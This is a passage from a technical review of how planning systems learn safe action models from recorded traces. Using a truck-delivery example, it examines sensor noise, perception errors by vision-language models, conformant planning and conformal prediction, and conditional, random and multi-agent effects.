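A second, independent wheel sensor would also distinguish the two worlds. In World 1, the two sensors would sometimes disagree, and in World 2 they would both show unlocked wheels at the same moments. The impossibility therefore applies to learning from one set of readings, but not to an approver who can order better measurements.

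### Missing values and rounding errors

A recording can also lack a value, for example because a sensor was switched off, but this is a much smaller problem. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* presents PI-SAM, a version of SAM learning that stays sound however many values are missing. PI-SAM uses a literal at a given step only if the recording contains its value both before and after the action.

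PI-SAM deletes a precondition only after a step that shows the relevant value both before and after the action. If the headlights were off before a successful move, then "the headlights are on" is certainly not a precondition. But if the value after the move is missing, the learner cannot determine whether the move switched them on. If it deleted the precondition without listing that effect, its model would allow moves with the headlights off and might predict the result wrongly.

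Learning requires more traces when values are missing from the recorded states. If each value has a 50% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, any two values are both recorded at a quarter of the steps, and the completeness guarantee requires four times as many traces. If one fluent is never recorded, no sound learner can allow any action, since every action might depend on that fluent.

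The paper's second algorithm, EPI-SAM, learns more from the same recordings. If the lamp was off before two successive actions and on after both, and its state in between was not recorded, at least one of the actions must have switched it on. An ordinary action model cannot express "at least one", so EPI-SAM passes the uncertainty to a different kind of planner, which looks for a plan that works in every case that is still possible.

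Both algorithms assume that every recorded value is correct. If the load sensor fails, PI-SAM ignores the reading when the log shows a blank. But when the log shows "no package", PI-SAM deletes the precondition, as the basic learner does, provided the value after Unload is also present.

File formats can turn a missing value into a wrong one. Planning programs commonly store a state as a list of the true fluents and treat everything else as false. A missing sensor reading then looks like a false value, which can make the learner drop a real precondition. Anyone planning to rely on PI-SAM should first check that the log marks missing readings differently from false values. Sensors should also be designed to return a blank when the signal is poor, because a blank can only reduce the number of plans the learned model allows.

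Numbers introduce another kind of error. In *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023) extend SAM learning to quantities such as fuel or the number of workers on a farm. They state that their definition of a safe model applies only if learning is free of numerical error, which they assume in their proofs. They discuss the effect of limited precision separately.

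Small numerical errors can add up. Suppose a trip uses 10.04 litres of fuel, and the log rounds this to 10. The error is invisible on one trip, but after 25 trips the truck has a litre less than the model predicts. A plan that needs that litre will fail. Anyone approving a plan with numeric conditions should check how much margin it leaves.

### Learners built for noise

Researchers have also designed learning algorithms that allow for errors in the recordings. These algorithms search for the model that best explains the recordings as a whole, so a single false reading has little effect.

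An early example is AMAN, which Zhuo and Kambhampati (2013) describe in *Action-Model Acquisition from Noisy Plan Traces*. It treats the correct traces as unknown, estimates how they relate to the noisy ones, and derives an action model from the estimates. The evidence that it works is experimental. According to a later paper by Zhuo, Kambhampati and a colleague, AMAN handles wrong actions in the log but not wrong states, which are the problem for a SAM learner.

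That later paper is *Learning Action Models from Plan Traces with Disordered Actions, Parallel Actions* (Zhuo, Peng and Kambhampati, 2019). Its algorithm, AMDN, does accept wrong states. It uses a form of the threshold repair, in which a fact that appears before an action more than a set number of times counts as evidence for a precondition. AMDN turns all such evidence into weighted constraints and searches for the model that maximizes the total weight of the satisfied constraints.

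They tested AMDN on three standard planning problems, with 120 traces for each. To create noise, they removed a percentage of the facts in each state and replaced the same percentage of the remaining facts with random ones. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, though more slowly than for AMAN and for ARMS, an older algorithm that assumes correct traces. They also extracted about 400 action sequences from cooking instructions on the web and compared the learned models with handwritten ones:

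| Number of sequences | AMDN | AMAN | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65.6% | 63.4% | 62.2% |
| 200 | 78.8% | 68.2% | 65.1% |
| 300 | 85.4% | 74.6% | 71.4% |
| 400 | 88.2% | 75.6% | 73.2% |

The measure counts wrong entries in the rules, so a model can score high and still contain an error that makes plans fail. Suppose the truck model's only error is in the rule for Unload, where one of the three possible preconditions is wrong. The measure averages this error with the perfect scores for effects and for the other two actions, which gives an accuracy of 96%, even though the model lets the planner unload packages that are not on the truck. Zhuo and colleagues leave the question of whether plans from AMDN's models can be executed to future work.

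In *Action Model Learning from Noisy Traces*, Lamanna and Serafini handle noisy sensors by calculating how probable each possible precondition and effect is, given the recordings. These probabilities are more informative than a yes or no, since an approver could insist on keeping every precondition that has even a small chance of being real. Mordoch and colleagues call this method NOLAM and list it among the algorithms that do not guarantee that plans will execute.

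The probability that a literal is a real precondition depends on the assumed sensor noise. As a simplified example, suppose the records show a literal as absent before three of 100 uses of an action. The literal may be a real precondition or an irrelevant fact that is false 5% of the time, and the two are equally likely before considering the records. The chance that it is a real precondition is 40% if the sensor is wrong 1% of the time, and 88% if the sensor is wrong 3% of the time.

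### Learning from images

Observation errors are a more serious problem with images, because a program must first infer from each image which fluents are true. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Lifted Action Models from Visual Traces* introduced ROSAME, which learns to interpret the images and model the actions at the same time, using image sequences in which the actions are named.

In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2026) removed the action names, so their program must also infer the actions. They found that mistakes can reinforce each other. If the program misclassifies a picture, a wrong action may fit that error, and a wrong rule may then fit both. To break these loops, they regularly take three or four traces and calculate the nearest logically consistent set of states, actions and rules, and the program then trains on it.

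In all six test settings, the program recovered the true action model exactly, although it misread some states and actions. Depending on the setting, it got 97.8% to 100% of the individual facts right, and 81.4% to 100% of the actions. A learner that weighs all the evidence together can therefore find the right rules despite imperfect readings. A SAM learner could not do this with the same readings. If errors were independent and occurred at the highest rate for facts, 2.2%, a real precondition would have an 11% chance of surviving 100 uses of its action.

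The experimental conditions were favourable. The program received the exact first and last state of each trace, the full vocabulary and 2,000 short traces per setting, 90% of them for training. Every image contained enough information to determine the state. The researchers also knew the true model, so they could confirm that the learned one was correct. An approver has no true model for comparison, and the self-reinforcing errors show that a set of readings and rules can fit together well and still be false.

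Later in 2026, Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, in *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, tested learning from images with parts hidden. Their program, NeSyAM, tracks how the state can change over the whole sequence, so an earlier or later image can help fill in what is hidden. They compared it with ROSAME-I, the version of ROSAME that works with images. Each program classified 191 pairs of an action and a fact by whether the action requires the fact, adds it, removes it or has nothing to do with it. In 90 of the pairs, the action requires, adds or removes the fact. The table gives the average number of correct classifications over three runs.

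| Images | NeSyAM, the 90 relevant pairs | ROSAME-I, the 90 relevant pairs | NeSyAM, all 191 pairs | ROSAME-I, all 191 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.0 | 87.0 | 118.3 | 183.3 |
| Random parts hidden | 88.3 | 61.3 | 124.7 | 107.7 |
| Parts involved in the action hidden | 89.3 | 68.0 | 113.7 | 127.0 |

NeSyAM rarely misses a relevant fact, even when parts of the images are hidden, but it also infers connections that don't exist. With complete images, it recognized only about 28 of the 101 irrelevant pairs as irrelevant. Kikaj and colleagues explain that a false precondition makes the model too restrictive and a false effect leads to wrong predictions.

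They say the problem arises because successful runs cannot show which of the facts that always held were necessary. A SAM learner keeps all of these facts as preconditions. ROSAME-I has a built-in bias toward keeping them, and NeSyAM has no such bias.

Neither of the 2026 papers guarantees that plans from the learned model will execute. Their results are evidence that such models are often right in simple simulated settings. That evidence may be enough when a failed action does little harm, but for an irreversible action, the approver would need further evidence about the rule for that specific action.

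### Finding the false readings

Some errors are easy to detect because they produce states that cannot exist. In the truck example, a single wrong value among the seven fluents always produces such a state. When the load sensor cut out, the recording showed a package that was nowhere, and a simple check of each state would have found the error. The basic SAM learner does not make this check. The check would miss errors in fluents that have no fixed relation to the others, such as whether a gate is open. It would also miss the error when a tracking system reports a single position that is wrong but possible.

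A learned rule can also contradict itself. If false readings make Unload seem to switch the headlights on in one trace and off in another, the learner will list both as effects. This can't happen when the rules are fixed and the recordings are correct, so a contradiction means that a reading or another premise is false.

A wrongly deleted precondition causes no contradiction, but a program can look for such errors by counting the recorded steps that support each deletion. If "the package is on the truck" was absent before one Unload and present before 300 others, that one step is either a real exception or an error, and someone should check the video or ask the operator. If nobody can confirm the reading, it is simplest to remove the step and learn the model again. The theorem holds for any set of correctly recorded steps, so removing a good one by mistake at most makes some plans unavailable.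 This review is feasible only if few deletions depend on rare readings.

Someone who knows the work can also catch errors by reading the finished rules. For example, a driver who reads that Unload doesn't require the package to be on the truck will see the mistake immediately.

The approver can compare a random sample of recorded values with the true values, measured by hand or with a better instrument. If 300 values contain no error, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. That may justify using a learner with a threshold, but 1% is far too high for the basic learner. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 values without an error. The sample has to come from the moments just before the actions that matter.

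## Checking the state from which the plan starts

Even if the learned action model is perfect, the soundness proof guarantees only that a plan works from the state the planner received, because the proof begins with both models in the same state. That state usually comes from sensors or from a program that interprets images, which can make the same kinds of mistakes now as when someone recorded the traces. If the state is wrong, the theorem is still correct, but it does not guarantee that the plan will work from the truck's actual state.

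### A package in the wrong place

The truck and the package are both at A, and the goal is to have the package at C. A camera program wrongly reports that the package is at B, so the planner returns a plan to collect it there. The table shows what happens when the truck carries out the plan in two versions of the world, one where B is empty and one where the camera program has misidentified a similar crate at B as the package.

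| Action | Prediction | If B is empty | If a crate stands at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from A to B | Truck at B | Truck at B | Truck at B |
| Load at B | Package on the truck | Fails | Crate on the truck |
| Move from B to C | Truck at C | Truck at C, empty, if the controller carries on | Truck at C with the crate |
| Unload at C | Package at C | Fails | Crate at C, package still at A |

The first Move works because its only real precondition is that the truck is at A, but it takes the truck away from the package. Load is the first action with a precondition that doesn't hold. An action model doesn't define what happens in that case, so the result depends on the machinery. A controller may stop, or a gripper may close on whatever is in front of it.

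A mistake about the crate is harder to notice. If the load sensor detects only that something is on the truck, every later reading will match the prediction, and a monitor will report a successful delivery.

A false reading can also cause harm without affecting any action. Suppose a constraint forbids the truck from entering any place where people are working, and the camera misses a crew at B. Even if the package really is at B and arrives safely at C, the truck will have driven through the crew's work area. A constraint that holds in the predicted states also holds in the real states only if both sequences start from the same state.

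### How many readings have to be right

A plan relies on an initial literal if an action, the goal or a constraint needs it and no earlier action makes it true. Under the real action model, the plan in the table relies on two initial literals, that the truck is at A and that the package is at B. Load also needs the truck to be at B, but the first Move makes that true.

Longer plans usually rely on more. If a plan relies on ten initial literals, and each reading is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is

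$$0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$$

So about one such plan in ten starts from a state that is wrong about something the plan relies on. For this to fall to one in a hundred, each reading would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

If each of ten readings is 99% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 90.4%. Dependence between the errors can lower that chance only to 90%, if no two errors ever occur together, and can raise it to 99%, if the errors always occur together.

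The 99% has to apply to the values that the planner acts on, which can be less reliable than the average reading. Suppose a gate is open 10% of the time, and a sensor is right 99% of the time whether the gate is open or closed. When the sensor shows an open gate, the gate is open only 92% of the time.

### Misreading a precondition that the action doesn't need

A plan usually relies on more initial literals under a conservatively learned model than under the real one, because the learned model keeps superfluous preconditions. With a grounded model learned from only the first truck trace, the plan in the table relies on seven initial literals instead of two.

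Misreading whether a superfluous precondition holds often does no harm. After three traces, the learned rule for moving the truck from A to B still requires that the package is not at C. Suppose the package is at C, the camera wrongly reports it at A, and the goal is only to have the truck at B. The planner sends the truck, which arrives as predicted because the real action doesn't depend on the package.

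However, the wrong value stays in the predicted state. The plan can then fail if a later action really needs the package to be at A, or if the goal or a constraint mentions its position. The error disappears if the real action makes the literal true anyway, as with "the headlights are on" in the earlier example. If the headlights are off but the sensor shows them on, the first move turns them on and the prediction is right again.

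So if only three of ten literals are really needed, the chance that those three readings are all right is 97%, not 90%. An approver can't identify the three from the learned model alone, but someone who knows the work may be able to.

A misreading can also make a true precondition look false. The planner then produces a roundabout plan or finds none. Superfluous preconditions increase the number of readings that can block a valid plan this way.

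### How well vision-language models read the state

Researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to supply the starting state. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on two sets of 75 tasks. In one set, an agent rearranges coloured blocks, and in the other, a simulated household robot does jobs such as setting a table.

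The model answers a yes-or-no question about each fluent, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and a classical planner makes a plan from the answers. The model then checks the preconditions before each action and the effects after it. If an answer conflicts with the action model, the program reads the whole state again and makes a new plan. The table gives the share of correct answers, followed by the share of tasks solved.

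| Model | Simple block tasks | Hard block tasks | Hard household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% / 96% | 98% / 36% | 82% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 100% | 98% / 48% | 70% / 0% |
| InternVL3 78B | 100% / 92% | 98% / 56% | 65% / 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 96% / 20% | 93% / 0% | 75% / 8% |

Each success rate comes from only 25 tasks, so the differences between the three models at 98% may be due to chance. The gap between getting 98% of answers right and completing about half of the tasks or fewer is much less likely to be due to chance. Merler and colleagues explain that one attempt can require up to 120 answers, and a single wrong one can ruin it. If each answer independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, all 120 would be right only 9% of the time. The models did better than that, presumably because many tasks need fewer answers and some errors are harmless or get corrected.

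A model with high average accuracy can also be very inaccurate on a single fluent. DeepSeek-VL2 answered 91% of the questions on the simple block tasks correctly but solved none of the tasks. It was right only 23% of the time about whether a block was the topmost in its column, which is a precondition of every move. In the household tasks, even the best models were right less than 90% of the time about whether something was open, within reach or next to something else.

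Five open models solved an average of 34% of the household tasks when they planned directly from the images, compared with 5% when they didn't. This doesn't mean that they read the scene better, because one of them, InternVL3.5 38B, solved 24% of the tasks with either the real images or a blank one.

The benchmark does not measure harm. In one run, the model misclassified an open window as closed, and the planner tried to open it. The simulator rejected the action and left everything as it was, but a real robot might have forced the window. The simulator also made the household tests easier by supplying the correct values for everything out of view.

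Errors in reading a scene can give the planner a wrong starting state, as two systems show. *UniPlan* (2026), which plans for mobile robots, failed in about 16% of cases. In the largest group of failures, 7.49% of all cases, the model found the right objects but misread their states, which left the planner with an unsolvable problem. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a fork that blends into a tabletop, so the vision program may miss it unless it looks from close up. If it does miss the fork, the starting state omits it. The paper attributes this error to the visual reading of the scene, not to its guarantee that the planned actions are applicable.

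### Planning for every state that is still possible

One remedy is *conformant planning*, which looks for a single sequence of actions that works from every starting state still considered possible, not just the best guess. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* defines such a plan as one in which no action runs in a state where its preconditions are false and every possible execution ends in a goal state.

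*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a robot putting away groceries. A vision-language model is 60% confident that the top shelf is clear and 95% confident that the bottom shelf is. A planner that accepts the more likely answer for each shelf treats both as clear. Its plan may send the robot to put the milk on the top shelf, where it hits a hidden object and knocks down a glass jar.

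If the two readings are independent, there are four possible states:

| Top shelf | Bottom shelf | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 57% |
| Blocked | Clear | 38% |
| Clear | Blocked | 3% |
| Blocked | Blocked | 2% |

The first two states add up to 95%, and the bottom shelf is clear in both, so a plan that uses the bottom shelf works from either. The soundness theorem applies to each state separately, so if the learned model is sound, the plan will work as long as the true state is one of the two.

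Conformant planning is in general computationally harder than classical planning. Palacios and Geffner translate conformant problems into classical ones in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*. The translation is simple for a basic SAM model, whose actions have fixed effects and a plain list of preconditions. The planner starts with only the literals that are true in every candidate state, and each action's preconditions must be among those literals or ones that earlier actions have made true. Superfluous preconditions cause problems here too, because uncertainty about a fact that doesn't affect the real action can rule out every plan.

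Sometimes no conformant plan exists. If the package may be at A or at B, the first Load fails in one of the two states, wherever the truck tries it. If Load instead did nothing when the package was absent, the truck could try at A, drive to B, try again, and unload at C, and this plan would work from both states. That requires a model with conditional effects and evidence that a failed attempt to load is harmless.

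Azran and Keren tested the approach with readings from GPT-4.1. Their program adds states to the set in order of probability and looks for the largest set that a single plan can handle. On images of stacked blocks, plans made from only the most likely state succeeded 16.7% of the time. The program raised this to 32.6%, but about two thirds of the tasks still failed. On a task with groceries on tables, the success rate rose from 70.7% to 80.0%.

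The remedy depends on the set containing the true state, and the probability a program assigns to this is weak evidence that it does. Azran and Keren found that when their program assigned a probability between 90% and 99%, the actual frequency differed from it by up to 11 percentage points. A set labelled 95% might therefore contain the true state only 84% of the time.

The program also assumes that readings are independent given the image, except that it rules out impossible states. Suppose it has ten readings that are each right 99% of the time, and it plans for the best guess and the ten states that differ from it in one reading. If errors are independent, this set contains the true state 99.6% of the time. If all ten readings are always wrong together, for example because of glare on the lens, the set contains the true state only 99% of the time, so the risk of missing it rises from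 0.4% to 1%.

A model may also give a confident answer about something the image doesn't show. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) give an example in which the model mistakes a radio behind a robot's gripper for a book in the robot's hand. They let the model give a third answer, that the image contains too little evidence, and treat a fluent with this answer as equally likely to be true or false unless earlier observations provide more information. This helps only if the model gives the third answer when the evidence is insufficient.

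### Sets of readings with a stated coverage rate

*Conformal prediction* is a better-founded way to choose the set. It uses the program's record on cases where people know the right answer, rather than the program's stated confidence.

Suppose the camera program gives a probability for each of the package's four possible positions. Staff collect 99 images with known positions and note the probability the program gave the true position in each. They want a coverage rate of 90%, so they use the tenth lowest of these probabilities, say 15%, as a threshold. For a new image, the program reports every position with a probability of at least 15%. If it gives 70% to B, 22% to A, 5% to C and 3% to the truck, it reports "A or B". This includes the true position, A, although the program's best guess was B.

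If the new image comes from the same conditions as the 99 calibration images, the reported set has at least a 90% chance of containing the true position. This holds even if the program's probabilities are badly wrong, though a poor program tends to produce larger sets.

The guarantee no longer applies if someone moves the camera or the packages get new wrapping. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes robust versions for such shifts, including the gap between a simulator and the real world, but they still need a limit on how large the shift can be.

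Even under the same conditions, the 90% coverage is an average over all images. If nine in ten images are taken in daytime, coverage could be 95% by day and 45% at night. The 90% rate is also not guaranteed for the cases in which the planner found a plan, the only ones an approver will see.

A plan that relies on several fluents needs higher coverage for each one. If ten sets each have 99% coverage, all ten are correct at least 90% of the time, whether or not their errors are independent. Raising that 90% to 99% in this way takes 99.9% coverage for each fluent, and a useful threshold at that level requires at least 999 calibration images.

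When no single plan works for every state in the set, the robot or a person has to look again. The survey describes systems in which a vision-language model suggests where to explore, and the robot keeps exploring until it can answer a question with the desired confidence. The calibration then has to cover the whole sequence of observations, because each one is another chance for error. If the package is at A or B and the truck is already at A, it may be enough for someone to check A for the package before the truck leaves.

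## Checking for conditional, random and outside changes

A plan can fail even if the fluents cover everything relevant, every recorded value is accurate and the planner has the correct starting state. The basic SAM learner also assumes that an action has the same effects every time and that nothing else changes the state. When either assumption is false, the learner can derive a wrong rule from perfect recordings.

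### A siren that sounds only when the alarm is armed

At one depot, Unload sets off a siren if the alarm is armed. The model has separate fluents for the alarm and the siren. In one trace, the alarm is armed and the siren is already sounding when the truck unloads. In another, the alarm is disarmed and the siren stays silent.

| Alarm | Siren before Unload | In the traces? | Predicted siren afterwards | Actual siren afterwards |
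|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | On | Yes | On | On |
| Disarmed | Off | Yes | Off | Off |
| Armed | Off | No | Off | On |
| Disarmed | On | No | On | On |

The siren doesn't change in either trace, so the learner lists no effect on it. The learner also deletes every precondition about the alarm and the siren, because each of those literals was false before one of the two runs. The model therefore allows Unload when the alarm is armed and the siren is off, and predicts that the siren will stay off. A plan can satisfy the constraint "the siren stays off" in every predicted state and still set off the siren when executed.

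The soundness proof relied on the fact that any effect missing from the learned model was already true before every recorded use of the action, since otherwise the action would have made it true. Here the siren was off before the second run, but Unload didn't turn it on because the alarm was disarmed.

Adding a trace of the missing case doesn't correct the basic learner's model. If the siren starts during even one recorded Unload, the learner lists "the siren is on" as an effect of every Unload. A planner might then unload a package to sound a warning while the alarm is disarmed, and the siren would stay off.

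### What the conditional learner assumes

The alarm has a fluent, unlike a hidden condition, so a learner with a richer form of rule can use it. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* presents Conditional-SAM, which allows each effect to have its own condition. For every action and every possible result, the algorithm starts with a list of all conditions that might trigger the result, then deletes the ones that the traces rule out.

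Suppose each condition in the siren example is a single literal. The siren stayed off in the second trace, so no literal that was true just before that Unload can be the trigger. "The alarm is armed" was false then, so it remains a possible trigger, and the learner forbids Unload when the alarm is armed and the siren is off. After two traces, the learner allows Unload only in the two recorded combinations of alarm and siren.

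In a third trace, the alarm is armed and the siren starts. If nothing else differs from the second trace, the armed alarm must be the trigger. If the headlights are also on in the third trace but off in the second, either the alarm or the headlights could be the trigger. The learner then allows Unload if the alarm is armed and the headlights are on, if the alarm is unarmed and the headlights are off, or if the siren is already on, because the result is certain in all these cases.

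The paper proves that the learned model is sound under three assumptions:

- The traces are complete and contain no errors.
- Each result of an action has only one triggering condition, with no alternatives.
- Someone has supplied a correct upper limit on the number of literals in a condition.

Suppose the siren sounds only when the alarm is armed and the door is open, but the limit is one literal. One trace shows the alarm armed with the door closed, and another shows it disarmed with the door open. The siren stays silent in both, so the learner rejects each fact as a trigger. If a third trace shows the alarm armed, the door open and the siren already on, the model will allow Unload when the alarm is armed, the door is open and the siren is off, and will predict that the siren stays off.

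Alternative triggers cause a similar error. If smoke also sets off the siren, one recorded siren in clean air is enough for the learner to rule out smoke as a trigger. With enough further traces, the model can allow unloading in smoke with the alarm disarmed and again predict no siren.

A high limit would avoid the first error but require far more data. With 20 fluents, there are 41 possible conditions of at most one literal, 801 of at most two and 9,921 of at most three, for each action and result. The paper proves that any algorithm that guarantees both soundness and approximate completeness needs a number of traces that grows exponentially with the limit.

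### Finding the conditions by experiment

A *quantified effect* is an effect on every object that meets some condition, whether or not the action names that object. Conditional-SAM can learn quantified effects if someone fixes the number of extra objects that a rule may mention. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes OHCAM, a learner that needs no such limit. In the paper's example, a robot wipes a plate with a sponge. A clean sponge cleans the plate, and a dirty one makes it dirtier. Wiping also knocks off a soda can standing on the plate, even though the can is not a parameter of the wiping action.

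OHCAM starts with the simplest explanations and adds literals to a condition one at a time, only where this could improve the fit. A wrong prediction makes an explanation less probable without eliminating it, so a single false reading has limited effect. OHCAM also experiments by choosing actions for which the remaining explanations predict different results.

The researchers compared the two learners on six planning domains, with 100 actions of training data. OHCAM chose its own actions, while Conditional-SAM received demonstrations from a planner that had the true model, with 20% random actions mixed in.

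| Domain | Tasks completed, OHCAM | Tasks completed, Conditional-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96% | 100% |
| Maintenance | 100% | 98% |
| Briefcase | 100% | 60% |
| Miconic | 100% | 82% |
| CityCar | 70% | 10% |
| Nurikabe | 96% | 0% |

In these figures, a task counts as incomplete whether the planner finds no plan or a plan fails during execution. The difference matters a great deal to an approver. Jewett and colleagues attribute Conditional-SAM's low scores in the larger domains to overly restrictive conditions, which suggests that the planner more often found no plan than produced one that failed.

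OHCAM's search provably finds the most probable explanation of the data, which is not the same as soundness. For the two siren traces, the simplest explanation is that Unload never affects the siren. This fits both traces perfectly, so OHCAM would make the same wrong prediction as the basic learner. It could correct the mistake by trying Unload with the alarm armed and the siren off, but that would set off the siren. Learning by trial is acceptable in this case, but not when the action can't be undone.

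OHCAM assumes that each quantified effect has a single explanation and that the affected object has some recorded relation, direct or indirect, to the action's parameters. A siren at another depot would violate the second assumption if no fluent recorded its radio link to the alarm.

OHCAM's tolerance of errors is useful on real equipment. With a robot arm whose perception and movements were wrong about 5% of the time, it learned models that solved all ten tasks with magnetic blocks and all five wiping tasks. A model without conditional effects solved only 20% of the magnetic-block tasks and 40% of the wiping tasks. Conditional-SAM assumes error-free traces, and its model produced no plan for any magnetic-block task.

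### Rare accidents

Chance breaks the rule that an action has fixed effects in a different way. Say that Unload breaks the package 1% of the time, regardless of the circumstances, and that a fluent records whether the package is broken. The probability that 50 recorded uses contain no breakage is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$$

The learner then predicts that packages always survive. For a plan that unloads 20 intact packages, the probability of breaking at least one is

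$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

The 50 successful unloadings don't reduce this 18%, because earlier outcomes don't affect the next package. It takes about 300 recorded uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breakage.

The model can represent Unload as never or always breaking the package, but not as breaking it 1% of the time. After a single recorded breakage, the basic learner therefore predicts that Unload always breaks the package, and a planner that has to deliver an intact package will find no plan.

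### Effects that only sometimes occur

Treating an occasional effect as certain is more dangerous when people want the effect. For example, load is supposed to close a lock that holds the package in place, but the lock closes only 70% of the time. Once one trace shows the lock closing, the learner lists the closed lock as an effect of load. Later traces in which the lock stays open don't remove it, because the basic algorithm never uses its rule for ruling out effects. If a constraint allows the truck to drive only with the lock closed, the model will show every trip as compliant, although the package is loose on 30% of trips.

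Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, explain why the original soundness guarantee cannot hold when actions have random effects. The guarantee rules out unexpected effects by relying on the fact that a literal absent after an action is not one of that action's effects. With random effects, an absent literal may still be an effect that did not occur that time.

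Their algorithm, SAM+, keeps the cautious preconditions but replaces each fixed effect with a range of probabilities. Let $n$ be the number of recorded uses before which a fact was false, and $k$ the number in which it became true. The range is

$$\left[0,\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right] \text{ if } k = 0, \qquad \frac{k}{n} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} \text{ if the results are mixed}$$

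Each range misses the true value with probability at most $\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5%, 50 unloadings without a breakage give a range of 0 to 6%, which includes the true breakage rate of 1%. If the lock closes in 70 of 100 uses, its range is 56% to 84%.

A plan depends on many such ranges, and each needs a smaller $\delta$ for all of them to be right at once. With eight fluents and the truck example's twelve grounded actions, the upper limit on the breakage rate after 50 clean uses rises from 6% to 16.5%. In the worst case, a plan with 20 uses then has a 97% chance of breaking something. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,200 uses without a breakage, which is practically impossible if the true rate is 1%.

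SAM+ therefore guarantees something weaker than soundness. The actions it allows can still be executed, but they reach the goal only with some probability. A planner can calculate a lower bound on this probability that is correct with high confidence. Given enough traces, the best policy (a rule that chooses each action according to the current state) succeeds nearly as often as the recorded runs did. If the operators delivered 90% of packages intact, the guaranteed success rate is roughly 90%.

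The completeness theorem assumes a very large number of traces. For the truck example, with four actions per run and both error parameters at 5%, the paper's formula gives more than five quadrillion. The lifted learner for fixed effects needed 324. The formula's number is sufficient, and far fewer traces may be enough in practice, but an approver can't cite the theorem to support a model learned from a few hundred runs.

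SAM+ also assumes that an action's random effects are independent. Suppose Load closes two locks, each of which fails 10% of the time, and either one can hold the package. The model would predict that both locks fail 1% of the time. But if the locks fail only when a voltage drop disables both, they fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as the model predicts.

Deng and Juba's newer algorithm is limited to actions with few possible sets of effects. It can represent this case because Load has only two such sets (both locks close or neither does). Twenty locks that fail separately would have about a million possible sets, so SAM+ would suit that case better.

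### A worker leaves while the truck unloads

Juba and colleagues assume that only the agent's actions change the state, which is often false at a busy depot. Suppose a worker is standing in the loading bay at C when the truck begins to unload, and walks away before the unloading finishes. The trace correctly records "the bay is empty" as false before Unload and true afterwards, so the learner adds "the bay is empty" to Unload's effects.

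A constraint may forbid the truck from moving while someone is in the bay. If a worker is there, a plan to unload a package and then drive satisfies the constraint under the faulty model, which predicts that the bay will be empty after the unloading. When the plan is executed, the worker is still in the bay and the truck drives at them.

Outside changes also matter during execution. Even with a perfect model of the truck, a second worker can step into the bay after the planner receives the starting state. No step in the plan includes this change, so the bay remains empty in the predicted states.

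Elapsed time can have the same effect even when no other agent is present. If refrigerated packages stayed cold on every short trip in the traces, the model predicts that they will stay cold however many trips they make, but they warm up over a whole afternoon of driving. If the street lights happened to come on while a truck was unloading, the learner may wrongly infer that Unload switches them on.

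### When several agents act at once

MA-SAM, the multi-agent learner by Mordoch and colleagues, addresses part of this problem by dropping the assumption that only one action happens at a time.

For example, a truck unloads while a forklift parks in the same bay, and the bay's light comes on. MA-SAM records that unloading, parking or both must switch on the light. If a later trace shows the truck unloading alone and the light staying off, parking must be what switches it on. Until then, MA-SAM leaves both actions out of its model.

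More data can therefore make the model less useful. In a block-stacking test, MA-SAM had learned to stack blocks after 45 recorded steps. In the next five, stacking happened at the same time as another action, and either might have caused a new fact that appeared. MA-SAM removed stacking from the model and could no longer solve any of the test problems. An extended version, MA-SAM+, can keep such a pair as a single combined action. In another domain, it solved 73% of problems after ten steps, while MA-SAM solved none.

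MA-SAM still assumes that effects are fixed and unconditional, that the traces record every fluent, and that the log records which agent performed each action. If the worker who left the bay is not in the log, MA-SAM can attribute the change only to Unload. Adding the worker's movements to the log would solve this but create a new risk. The paper assumes that a central controller plans for all the agents, so a plan may include "the worker leaves the bay" as a step. Someone has to make sure the worker receives that instruction and follows it.

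Two cranes that lift a heavy crate together violate MA-SAM's assumption that agents don't change each other's results. If both actions are logged as Lift, MA-SAM learns that Lift raises the crate, and its model may allow one crane to attempt the lift alone. Mordoch and colleagues discuss weaker assumptions about conflicts between agents. For instance, if every conflict involves at most two actions, three actions can be allowed at once if each pair of them has been seen performed together.

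None of this covers changes not caused by an agent in the log, such as those caused by the weather. Juba and Stern leave open whether their approach can learn outside effects. Until it can, the most practical protection is often physical, such as a fence that keeps people out of the bay while the truck records its traces and carries out the plan.

### One set of traces, several explanations

When an action has mixed results, someone has to decide which kind of learner to use, and the traces may not settle the question. The lock that closes 70% of the time could have any of these causes:

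| Cause of the failures | A second attempt with the same truck | Suitable learner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Works 70% of the time | Stochastic |
| A worn catch on some trucks, with a fluent for it | Fails again | Conditional |
| A worn catch on some trucks, with no fluent for it | Fails again | None until someone adds the fluent |
| A helper who sometimes pushes the lock shut | Works if the helper pushes it | Multi-agent, if the log includes the helper |

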